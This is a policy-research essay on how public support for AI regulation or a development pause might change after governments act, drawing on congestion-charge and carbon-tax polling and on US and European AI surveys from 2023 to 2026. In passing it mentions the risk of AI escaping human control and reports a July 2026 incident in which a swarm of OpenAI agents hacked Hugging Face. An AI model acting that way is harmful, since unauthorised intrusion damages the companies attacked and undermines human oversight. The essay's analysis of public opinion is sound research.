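### How far the comparison with AI carries

During the pandemic, people could follow the danger in daily counts of infections and deaths. When infections fell after a lockdown, they could credit the government, deservedly or not. No similar count exists for the risk that an AI system will escape human control, and opponents of a pause could present the absence of a disaster as proof that the pause was unnecessary. The large gains in approval that followed success in the American outbreak experiment would then be hard to reproduce.

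Many people also knew someone who had caught the virus, whereas people have not seen most of the AI harms that a pause is meant to prevent. Support for a pause therefore depends more on whom they believe. A government order could be unusually important evidence of the danger, but companies and rival politicians could dispute it more easily than a rising death toll.

Lockdowns restricted almost everyone from the first day and depended on millions of people changing how they lived. An AI slowdown would affect companies first, and a regulator could enforce much of it without asking the public to do anything. Most people would have less reason to tire of it but also less reason to pay attention, while the companies would have strong reason to campaign against it from the start.

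## Public opinion before and after climate and traffic policies

People expected lockdowns to end because they were emergency measures. A licensing scheme or compute limit for AI would probably last much longer, which makes it more like a congestion charge or a carbon tax. Governments introduced several of these despite strong opposition, and pollsters surveyed the public before and after. The surveys can show whether people come to accept a rule after living with it, which is a separate question from whether they then want a stricter one.

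### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers up to €2 each time they crossed a ring around the inner city, with a maximum of €6 per day (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012, *The Stockholm congestion charges*). The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised in 2002 that there would be no such charge. But the Social Democrats then needed the Greens' support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial in return.

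Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked how people would vote in a referendum on the charge.

| Survey | Stage | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
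| December 2007 | Charge now permanent | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge now permanent | 50% | 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge now permanent | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

The trial ended before a referendum in September 2006, in which 53% voted to keep the charge. The city brought it back a year later. The surveys covered slightly different areas, but this made a difference of only about 3 points.

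The last column, which people usually quote, overstates the later growth in support. It rose by 12 points between April 2006 and December 2007, but the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose by only 4. Opposition fell by 15 points, and the undecided share more than doubled. Many opponents seem to have become indifferent to the charge rather than supportive of it.

Eliasson calculated that changes in people's beliefs about the charge's benefits and their own costs would have produced only a small part of the rise in support on their own. The most common explanation for the rise is that people saw the benefits, and traffic across the ring did fall by about 22% and congestion by 30% to 50%. But the share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006, and by 2010 it was back to roughly its 2004 level while support stayed high. Support also more than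 tripled among people who thought the charge had no effect, and rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who often paid it.

Visible benefits may still have mattered indirectly. The share of newspaper articles positive about the charge rose from 3% to 42% once the trial began, so people who noticed no change on their own journeys could read that the charge was a success.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. Before the Stockholm trial, people feared crowded trains, jammed ring roads and having to rearrange their lives, but little of this happened. Car owners' answers implied that they had cut their trips across the ring by 5% to 10%, while private trips had fallen by about 30%, so they had adapted more than they noticed. People also tend to dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so a driver who would not have paid for a faster journey might object to losing it later. A comparison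 with Helsinki and Lyon supports the familiarity explanation. People there held views on congestion charges much like those in Stockholm before the trial, and the only difference that could explain Stockholm's later support was its residents' experience of a charge.

People may also accept a policy because they think it is inevitable. Eliasson cites research in which people were more positive about road pricing if they believed it was coming anyway. This could explain part of the change after the referendum, but probably not the 19-point rise during the trial, because voters knew then that they could soon abolish the charge.

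The referendum also gave the charge the democratic approval it had lacked, and the centre-right parties that had opposed it took office and agreed to spend the revenue on a new road. Hårsman and Quigley (2010), in *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*, matched the referendum results to data on commuting. According to Eliasson, they found a strong correlation between a party's official position and its voters' attitudes. Once no large party opposed the charge, few voters heard arguments against it.

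People who have experienced a policy do not always vote for it. Gothenburg introduced its own congestion charge in January 2013, and its residents then rejected it in a consultative referendum.

People in Stockholm also forgot that they had changed their minds. The share who would vote yes rose by about 19 points between 2005 and 2006, but only 13% said in 2007 that they had become more positive during 2006. Asking people whether an AI law changed their view of a pause would therefore be a poor substitute for asking about the pause before and after the law.

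### British Columbia's carbon tax

British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in July 2008 and used the revenue to cut other taxes. The Pembina Institute (2014), a Canadian energy think tank, reports that support for the tax fell as low as 40% when it began and reached 64% in November 2012. This rise after the tax began looks similar to the one in Stockholm.

However, the tax began at an unusually bad time. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, reports that an unrelated rise in petrol prices that spring made people uneasy, and that the opposition New Democrats responded with a campaign to "axe the tax". Some of the later recovery in support might have happened anyway as the price shock passed.

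Polls in other provinces provide a better test. The polling firm Environics asked people in British Columbia whether they supported the tax, and people elsewhere in Canada whether they would support a similar one. After adjustment for traits such as age and income, opposition in British Columbia was 17 points lower in 2014 than in 2008. In Canada as a whole, where only about an eighth of the respondents lived in British Columbia, it was 15 points lower. The estimated effect of living with the tax is the difference between these declines, about 2 points, which is well within the margin of error.

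Comparing British Columbia with the rest of Canada could miss part of the carbon tax's effect on opinion if other Canadians became more favourable to the tax because they saw that the province's economy had not suffered. Studies of the tax found that it cut emissions by 5% to 15% with little overall effect on the economy. Still, if researchers had polled only British Columbia, they would have credited the tax with a change in opinion that happened across the country.

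### Rebates that people did not notice

In April 2019, Canada's federal government imposed a carbon tax on provinces without an adequate carbon pricing scheme of their own and returned the revenue to households. About 80% of households received more than they paid. If benefits build support, the policy should have become popular quickly.

Researchers surveyed 899 Canadians about carbon pricing five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In Ontario, support ended within 2 points of where it had started. In Saskatchewan, it rose by 5 points, but only to 32%. Support varied much more by party. In the last survey, 75% of Liberal supporters in Ontario and 81% in Saskatchewan backed carbon pricing, compared with 32% and 13% of Conservatives.

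Many people did not know about the rebates, which arrived as a credit on their tax return. Just after the rebates went out, only 55% of Ontarians in the survey knew they had received one, and the average Ontarian underestimated its size by about a third. In Switzerland, 85% of residents did not know about their rebate, which they had received for more than ten years as a discount on their health insurance.

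The researchers then tested whether telling people about their rebate would increase support for the tax. In Canada, they showed a random half of 605 respondents a mock tax return with their own rebate on it. Support for the tax did not change. People who saw their rebate were more likely to think it did not cover what the tax cost them, mainly among Conservatives. Seeing the rebate may have made them think harder about the tax.

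In Switzerland, the researchers asked a random half of respondents to look up the rebate on their insurance forms. This raised support for the existing tax by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but had no clear effect on support for a small or large increase. People who learn that a policy benefits them may want to keep it without wanting to expand it. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have increased both the tax and the rebate.

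These experiments tested the effect of telling people about a benefit they already had. A monthly cheque in the post might have worked better if it had been sent from the start, before the parties had given the tax a lasting reputation.

### Canada's withdrawal in 2025

Canada's federal carbon charge on consumers lasted six years. In March 2025 Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, set it to zero from 1 April, and British Columbia ended its own consumer carbon tax that day. The Conservatives had campaigned against the federal charge for years with the slogan British Columbia's New Democrats had used in 2008.

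British Columbians had lived with their tax for almost 17 years, so familiarity does not make a policy safe from repeal. The federal charge had also risen from 20 to 80 Canadian dollars per tonne, and inflation had made people more sensitive to fuel costs. Voters who had got used to a small tax may not have accepted a larger one.

Both governments kept a carbon price on large industrial polluters, a charge that few voters see on a bill. An earlier study of carbon pricing in British Columbia and California found that making the price less visible had helped it survive. Visibility mostly helps a policy's opponents if people notice its burdens but not what it achieves.

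Stockholm's charge was at least as visible as Canada's tax, since drivers paid it every time they crossed the ring. The clearest difference is that every large party in Stockholm came to accept the charge, while one of Canada's two largest parties kept fighting the tax. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference in public opinion came from party support and how much from Stockholm's emptier roads.

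### Competence, honesty and shared values

In *The role of trust in citizen acceptance of climate policy*, Kitt, Axsen and colleagues (2021) separated three kinds of trust that most surveys combine. In April 2019 they asked 1,552 Canadians whether they supported weak and strict versions of five policies. They then asked respondents how much they trusted the national government's competence and integrity on climate change, and how similar its values were to their own.

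The table shows how many people supported each version. The last two columns compare people who were alike on the other measures and show how much higher support was (on a five-point scale) for each extra point of trust (on a four-point scale).

| Policy | Support for weak version | Support for strict version | Trust in competence | Trust in integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 42% | 27% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
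| Subsidies for electric vehicles | 70% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Low-carbon fuel standard | 76% | 71% | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Vehicle emissions standard | 76% | 73% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Quota for electric vehicle sales | 57% | 48% | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Trust in the government's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted support for all five policies. Trust in its integrity and shared values clearly mattered only for the carbon tax. People who pay a tax have to trust the government with their money, while a rule for carmakers mainly requires officials who understand cars and fuel. AI licensing and compute limits resemble the rules for carmakers, so this is some evidence that perceived competence would also matter most for public support of those policies.

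Many people will support a rule for companies even if they don't think the government is competent. Only 38% of respondents trusted the national government's competence on climate change, while 76% supported the weaker vehicle emissions standard, so at least half of the standard's supporters lacked that trust.

The results also suggest that trust in an industry can raise or lower support for regulating it, depending on the kind of trust. People who thought carmakers were competent were more likely to support the emissions standard, while people who thought they were honest were less likely to. Kitt and colleagues suspect that respondents were thinking of carmakers' skill at building electric cars when they judged competence. If so, people may be more willing to accept a demanding rule when they believe companies can meet it. An AI company that showed it could pass strict safety tests might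 therefore increase public support for making such tests compulsory.

Liu's *The role of trust in public acceptability of energy projects*, by contrast, found that trust in integrity was more strongly and consistently linked to acceptance than trust in competence. It examined Dutch opinion on natural gas extraction, which was causing earthquakes in the region, and the pattern was similar in four rounds of surveys. Another Dutch study found the same for support for phasing out natural gas. It also found that people thought national institutions were more skilled than local ones but less honest and open.

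People who live above a gas field may worry most about whether officials are putting revenue ahead of their safety. The same doubt could arise about AI if a government regulates AI companies while counting on them for economic growth. A national AI agency might then seem competent but still fail to win support. Fairbrother (2024) notes in *Political trust and public support for climate policy in Europe* that most earlier studies asked only whether people trusted politicians, so there is little evidence from other countries on which kind of trust matters more.

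### Trust compared with fairness and effectiveness

A 2022 meta-analysis combined 89 datasets from 33 countries, with 119,465 participants, to find out which factors correlate with support for climate taxes and laws. The table shows some of these correlations.

| What people think or feel | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
| The policy is fair | 0.65 |
| The policy is effective | 0.54 |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 |
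| Perceived risk from climate change | 0.31 |
| Trust | 0.23 |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 |

Support was linked much more closely to whether people thought a policy was fair across society (0.73) than to whether they thought it was fair to them personally (0.17). Fairness and effectiveness were also more closely linked to support for regulations than for taxes and other economic policies. This is relevant to AI because most measures to slow its development are regulations.

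Trust looks unimportant by comparison, yet Fairbrother's review *Public opinion about climate policies* attributes opposition to carbon taxes largely to political distrust. Bäckström (2025), in *Trust more important than cost in climate policy*, describes research by Fairbrother that ranks trust above cost. These claims are compatible with the meta-analysis if trust affects support by shaping people's beliefs about the policy. For example, someone who trusts the government may expect the policy to work. The usual argument, which Devine, Stoker and Jennings set out in *Political trust and climate policy choice*, is that trust makes up for some of a policy's cost and uncertainty.

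If trust had a correlation of 0.4 with perceived effectiveness and influenced support only through it, trust's correlation with support would be 0.4 × 0.54, or about 0.22, almost exactly what the meta-analysis found. Trust could therefore be an important cause of support and still rank low on the list.

Trust in bodies that carry out policy, such as courts and the civil service, correlated with support at 0.43, about twice the 0.21 for trust in parties and governments. An independent AI agency with a good reputation might therefore increase support for a licensing scheme more than a popular president would, although the researchers describe such comparisons as exploratory.

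These are all correlations, and people who already like a policy tend to call it fair and effective. In Stockholm, belief in the charge's benefits strongly predicted who supported it in every survey, but hardly explained why support grew. Similarly, perceived risk was the best predictor of who supported an AI slowdown in Bullock and colleagues' American data, but something else might cause most of the change in support after a new law.

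### Explaining the policy or the danger

*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and included an experiment. Videos explaining how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that only showed the effects of climate change did not. Support depended mainly on whether people thought a policy would reduce emissions, how they thought it would affect poorer households, and whether they expected their own household to gain or lose.

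For AI, this is mild evidence against relying on the danger signal. If people already know about a danger, another reminder may do little, and they instead need a reason to think that a particular policy would help. Many Americans are already in this position with AI, since most say it is developing too fast. A regulator that blocked a model and explained how it had found the fault might therefore gain more support than one that only warned the public.

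But climate change has been in the news for decades. People have had much less time to form a view of the risks from advanced AI, and the experiments on headlines showed that their estimates of those risks can still change.

### Whether more policy reduces demand

Testing the thermostatic response requires a question about whether the government should go further, asked in the same words for many years.

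Wlezien's study of American spending found the predicted pattern, and environmental protection was one of the five social programmes it covered. Later responses to a long-running Gallup question also fit the pattern. In 2006, about six in ten Americans said the government was doing too little to protect the environment. By 2010, after Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush as president, fewer than half did. By 2018, when the Trump administration was loosening environmental rules, the share was back to about six in ten.

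The swings may also have other explanations. The 2010 poll followed a deep recession, which may have made people less willing to pay for a cleaner environment, whatever the government was doing. Many people also judge a president's record by party and may not have had a particular rule in mind. The polls are still evidence against the idea that demand disappears for good once a government acts, because demand returned when policy changed direction.

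Support for British Columbia's carbon tax grew while the province was raising it. This can be consistent with the thermostatic response because Environics asked whether people supported the tax, not whether it should be higher. A person can come to accept a tax of 30 dollars and still oppose one of 50. In the Swiss experiment, which separated these attitudes, support rose only for the existing policy.

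The same distinction matters for AI, because polls taken after a licensing law takes effect could show growing support for licensing and falling support for a pause. As in the thermostat example, the fall would not by itself prove that the public had become complacent.

### What people would see of an AI slowdown

Stockholm's drivers could compare the roads in January 2006 with how they had been a month earlier. A successful AI slowdown would prevent a harm, so the public would have no similar change to observe.

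A trial period would not solve this problem. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without a pause and 1% with an effective one. A year without a catastrophe is then 98% likely if the pause does nothing and 99% likely if it works. Someone who initially thought the pause was 50% likely to work should raise that estimate to only about 50.3% after a quiet year. By contrast, a 22% fall in traffic gives strong evidence within a few weeks that a traffic policy works.

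People could more easily see that the drawbacks of a pause were smaller than they had feared. If they could still use their existing AI systems, many might notice little change, just as most Stockholm drivers hardly noticed that they were driving less. That could weaken opposition even if nobody could tell whether the pause had made them safer. This effect would weaken over time, as patients and businesses heard about what they might have had without the pause.

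A regulator could also publish results that people can check, such as dangerous faults that it found before release and companies then fixed. This would favour licensing over a pause or a compute limit, because a licensing agency examines models and can report what it finds, while a pause stops companies from building the models it would examine.

Fairness may be easier to demonstrate than safety. Voters can see whether a rule applies to large companies as well as small ones, and whether the government exempts its political allies. A slowdown whose costs fell mainly on AI companies would be more like Canada's popular vehicle standards than its carbon tax. If consumers bore visible costs, such as higher prices for AI services, opponents could campaign against them.

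## AI opinion around visible government action, 2023 to 2026

Eliasson could follow opinion on Stockholm's congestion charge for seven years because pollsters kept asking how people would vote on it. Polling on AI regulation is newer and less consistent. Governments took many of their most visible steps in 2026, and pollsters have asked only a few questions in the same words before and after any of them. Those questions are mostly about the pace of AI, the government's record and trust, so they are only indirect evidence about support for a pause or a licensing scheme.

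### What governments and companies did

| Date | Government action | What it meant for companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House announces voluntary commitments | Leading AI companies promised safeguards |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order | New federal standards for AI safety and security |
| 2024 | European Union adopts the AI Act | Binding rules that take effect in stages |
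| June 2026 | President Trump signs an executive order | A voluntary scheme for showing top models to the government before release |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department acts against Anthropic, the developer of Claude | Anthropic had to withdraw two models until 1 July |
| 2 August 2026 | European Commission gains enforcement powers under the AI Act | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers |
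| 29 September 2026 | White House announces a new agreement with the industry | Companies promised outside safety assessments and tighter internal controls |
| Autumn 2026 | Members of Congress put forward three major bills | Nothing yet, since none had become law by 4 December |

The Commerce Department's order came closest to what people might picture as a regulator blocking a dangerous model. The department used export controls, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request.

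Companies took steps of their own in the same months. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, that covered its most capable models. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that Trump objected because he feared China would gain an advantage.

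These events could have moved opinion in either direction even if no government had acted, because a developer's call for a slowdown gives people a reason to worry and a developer's pause may reassure them. Polls from September onwards therefore can't isolate the effect of official action.

### Opinion in repeated polls

Two pollsters each asked a question before June's events and repeated it soon afterwards. From 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, and it asked again with the same answer options from 25 to 27 July (YouGov, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares responses from February and March with those from June and July to a question about whether the government has done too little to regulate AI.

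Longer series come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Fox News polling on confidence in the federal government.

| What respondents said | Pollster | Results |
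|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | 65% (May–June 2026), 63% (July 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% (February–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 69% (April 2025), 74% (March 2026) |
| They want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025), 66% (October 2026) |
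| They are confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly | Fox News, in RealClearPolling | 39% (2023), 36% (January 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| They trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025), 27% (2026) |

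Demand for regulation rose a little in all three series that measure it, whereas the thermostatic response and the reassurance effect both predict a fall after a government acts. But only the Annenberg and Navigator figures were collected both before and after a US government action in 2026, and much else happened between the two Navigator polls.

The American government was trying to reduce AI regulation during the period covered by Quinnipiac's two polls on the subject. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes Trump's AI action plan of July 2025, which aimed to cut regulation and stop states from passing their own AI laws. The share of people saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose by 5 points between the polls, as the thermostatic response predicts. Part of that rise came from undecided people making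 up their minds. Among those who gave an opinion, the share rose from 82% to 85%.

People also became more worried about AI itself in those 11 months. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by about 8 points. In Wlezien's terms, the preferred level of regulation (P*) probably rose while the actual level (P) fell, so the thermostatic response may have added little.

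The public's view of the government's competence barely changed. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, much as in 2023. Biden's executive order and Trump's change of course both came between the first and last of these polls. If neither changed how competent people thought the government was, it may be hard to increase trust enough to make people readier to accept a slowdown. The last poll, in January 2026, was too early to capture any effect of the Commerce order.

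Comparing results from different pollsters is no substitute for repeating the same question. In a poll for The Center Square, a news service, 45% of registered voters said in early June that there was too little government regulation of AI. Annenberg's figure a few weeks later was 68%, but the gap doesn't show an equally large rise in support for regulation. Annenberg's earlier figure was 65%, and about a fifth of the voters in the Center Square poll gave no opinion, compared with 1% of Annenberg's respondents.

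### After the voluntary commitments of 2023

Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reports a survey conducted shortly after the White House announced the commitments. Most Americans supported them and thought they would make a good future with AI more likely. Most also wanted them to be more than voluntary. Trust was low both in companies to develop AI responsibly and in the federal government to regulate it.

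This is mild evidence against crowding out. Malhotra and colleagues found that reading about voluntary action by a whole industry reduced people's interest in a strict rule, whereas the people Ipsos surveyed approved of voluntary action and still wanted a law. But that law would only have made the same promises compulsory, which is a smaller step than adding stricter ones, so even people who wanted no further safeguards would have supported it. Ipsos also hadn't asked the question before the announcement, so demand for a law could have been higher then.

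Dreksler and colleagues describe a rise in concern from 38% to 52% of Americans, ending with a survey in August 2023, a few weeks after the commitments were announced. Concern might have risen further without the commitments, but they can't have reassured people enough to offset everything else that raised concern that year.

Gallup's figures suggest that official action later calmed people. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% between 2023 and 2025, after Biden's order and the EU's law, and rose to 39% after Trump changed course. The results by age don't fit this explanation. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% to 36% between 2023 and 2025, then to 47% in 2026. Young adults lived under the same government as everyone else, so policy alone can't explain why their opinion moved in the opposite direction between 2023 and 2025.

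### Before and after June 2026

Annenberg's survey is the best available test of whether June's events reduced demand for regulation. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times, so a change in who took part cannot explain shifts in their answers. Among these people, the share who said the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1). In the full samples, the share who thought the government had done about the right amount fell from 26% to 22%.

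The interval leaves almost no room for an overall fall in demand. The Commerce order could still have reduced demand if something else was pushing it up, and the Quinnipiac figures offer a rough way to allow for that. They rose by about 5 points in 11 months, or 1.7 points in the four months between Annenberg's surveys. Subtracting this trend gives

3.4 − 1.7 = 1.7 points

as the estimated effect of June's events, with an interval from about −2.0 to 5.4. The real uncertainty is greater, because Quinnipiac's wording was different and its trend might not have continued at the same rate.

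Many people may have missed the order. In Verasight's June survey, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute between Anthropic and the government to say whom they trusted more. If only the other 44% reacted, a 2-point fall in the whole population would mean a fall of about 4.5 points among them. The order did not draw people's attention to AI in general either. In Annenberg's first survey, 45% had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI, compared with 43% in its second.

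There was no sign that the government's action made people see AI as more dangerous. The share of Annenberg's respondents who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points, well within the margin of error. The share of YouGov's respondents who thought AI was advancing too quickly also fell. These questions may be too broad to detect such an effect, because someone could conclude that Anthropic's two models were dangerous without changing their forecast for the next ten years.

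Annenberg's survey also happens to allow a sharper test, because Annenberg interviewed 652 people from 16 to 28 June, while Anthropic's models were unavailable, and 668 from 7 to 19 July, after they had returned. If blocking a model alarms or reassures people, the two groups might have answered differently. Each group has a margin of error of about 5 points, so only a difference of roughly 7 points or more would be distinguishable from sampling error. Annenberg's report combines the two groups.

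Opinion among Republicans is harder to interpret. The share who told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% to 56%, while among independents it rose from 59% to 65%. If about a third of each sample was Republican, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 8 points, so the 10-point fall may be real. Republicans may have felt reassured when an administration they trusted took action. But reassurance should also have made them more satisfied with the government's record, and the share who told Annenberg that the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%, although that rise is within the margin of error.

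### Verasight's survey during the withdrawal

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports the survey closest in time to the Commerce order. The company began interviewing 1,690 adults on 18 June, six days after the order. In that survey, 81% supported power to block a risky release, and 49% wanted the government to have the final say on safety, while 15% wanted the companies to have it. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the model at the centre of the dispute was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

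Verasight had not asked these questions before 12 June, so its poll doesn't show whether the government's action won people over. Support for blocking risky systems could have been 75% in May and risen after the order, or 87% and fallen because people felt the government was already dealing with the problem.

The AI Policy Institute's survey of 10 and 11 June, just before the order, does not fill the gap. In it, 65% wanted compulsory government review of the most advanced models, 16 points below Verasight's figure. However, the institute let people say they were not sure, and Verasight did not. Excluding the undecided raises the institute's figure to 75% and reduces the difference to 6 points. The rest could easily come from the wording, since the institute asked about reviewing any advanced model and Verasight asked about blocking a model that the government had found to be risky.

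Verasight's report gives the survey dates as 18 to 29 June, but its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives 18 to 19 June for the same 1,690 people. The shorter period seems more likely, because Verasight published the report on 29 June. Anthropic's models were unavailable throughout both periods, but people interviewed in late June would have had more time to hear about the dispute. The two pages also differ by one percentage point on two results (80% for blocking a release and 16% for companies having the final say), probably because of rounding.

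The question about Anthropic is weaker evidence of trust in government than it looks. Fewer than half of respondents chose a side, and about two-thirds of those, or 30% of all respondents, chose the government. Republicans favoured the government by 38% to 9%, which suggests that some people were judging the president or the company rather than anyone's skill at testing models.

People were also sceptical of the industry's own ideas for regulation. In the same survey, 43% thought these proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% mainly to protect the public. This distrust is another reason to expect less crowding out from a voluntary AI code than Malhotra and colleagues found in their experiments.

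### The autumn of 2026

Quinnipiac conducted its next AI poll before Trump announced the new agreement with the industry on 29 September, although it released the results the day after the announcement. It interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The AP-NORC poll ended on 28 September. Both polls are therefore baselines for measuring the agreement's effect.

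The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. Since 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, many of the people who put safety first evidently also wanted to keep that lead.

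Answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life had hardly changed since March. The Commerce order, several serious incidents and the companies' warnings all came between the two polls. Their effects may have cancelled each other out, or people may not connect such events with their daily lives.

Only Navigator Research repeated an earlier poll question after the September agreement. In October, 66% wanted more regulation, 6 points more than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. Interest in new rules had therefore not fallen after the June order and a further set of voluntary promises. Navigator also found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. A White House agreement with company leaders gives the main roles to government and industry, which people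 trust less.

The bills in Congress are too recent for their effect on public opinion to be tested, and a bill that has not passed is unlikely to make anyone think the problem has been dealt with. The 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill comes from a single survey. Common Dreams reports that the bill's pause would last until a new federal body had set rules for AI safety. If Congress created the body without the pause, repeating the survey question would show whether people still wanted development to stop.

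### Europe and the UK

If the thermostatic response holds in Europe, public demand for regulation should fall after the AI Act and rise when governments loosen the rules. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reports that the European Commission moved to loosen them in 2025 by dropping a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI and proposing to simplify the AI Act.

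In April 2025, AlgoSoc surveyed 6,961 people in Denmark, the Netherlands and four countries outside Europe. In all six, people opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions and wanted the government to decide whether AI was safe. They also thought that rules should apply only to high-risk systems, so many may have been content with the EU's existing approach. But a single survey can't show whether demand for regulation rose as the Commission changed course.

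No repeated survey question covers 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Few Germans had heard of the AI Act, so most people probably did not notice the change, and it is unlikely to have reduced demand.

The UK seems to offer a clearer case. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Parker (2025) points out in *Great (public) expectations* that 18 months after the election the government had not proposed a bill, and the technology secretary had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. Parker, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that the British public "have never wanted regulation more".

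The share of people who said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose by 10 points between surveys in 2022–23 and 2024. This rise is the best-known evidence for the claim that the delay to Labour's AI bill increased public support for regulation, but impatience with the bill did not cause it. Labour had only just promised the bill when the second survey took place, and most of the delay came afterwards.

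Parker also describes a poll of 1,928 British adults from late 2025, when the delay was obvious. 89% agreed that nobody should roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down", and 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries was important even if it meant lighter rules. The question most similar to one in the institute's previous survey asked about power to halt the use of AI tools found to cause harm. Support was 89%, compared with 88% for the similar power in the earlier survey. Support had little room to rise, so the flat result is weak evidence either way.

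The thermostatic response does not clearly predict that demand for regulation will rise after a delay. Postponing a bill, unlike repealing a law, does not lower the level of regulation, so demand should rise only among people who had already counted the promised law as part of what the government was doing. Delay might damage trust more than it raises demand. In the late-2025 poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. People with that worry doubt the government's motives, so a more expert regulator might not win their trust.

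### What else moved opinion

AI systems improved throughout these years, and people noticed. Between Gallup's 2023 and 2026 surveys, the share who said AI was worse than people at a task fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots and that the share who had used ChatGPT had more than doubled since 2023. Using AI could make people either less afraid of it or more aware of what it can do.

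Several frightening incidents occurred between the polls. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Claims Journal, incidents like this led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to promise to slow development of the most advanced models. The hack happened in the same month as YouGov's second poll and half of Annenberg's interviews, so alarm over it could have hidden any reassuring effect of the Commerce order. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that concern about AI was "rising quickly" by September.

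Fear for jobs grew more than demand for regulation. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, which may help explain why they turned against AI faster than older people. The share who told Quinnipiac they would oppose a data centre in their community also rose, from 65% in March to 72% in September, and Claims Journal links the backlash to rising electricity prices. Government action on model safety addresses neither worry, so people who hold them would have little reason to be reassured by it.

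Party loyalty affects how people see both the dangers of AI and the government. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party was better at dealing with it. Neither party has a clear reputation on AI, so politicians may still be able to persuade voters who already like them.

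Verasight tested one such cue by telling a random subset of respondents that Bernie Sanders sponsored the stock-transfer proposal. His name made little difference in the whole sample, but support was 11 points lower among Republicans who saw it (48% compared with 59%). If Republicans made up about a third of the sample, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points among them, so the effect is probably real.

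The proposal would not slow AI development, and Sanders is an unusually well-known left-wing politician. But any visible government action is associated with a president, a minister or a party. If naming the sponsor reduced support by 11 points among a third of the population and did not affect anyone else's, overall support would fall by almost 4 points. That is larger than the 3-point effects that the proposed experiment on a blocked model would need thousands of people to detect.
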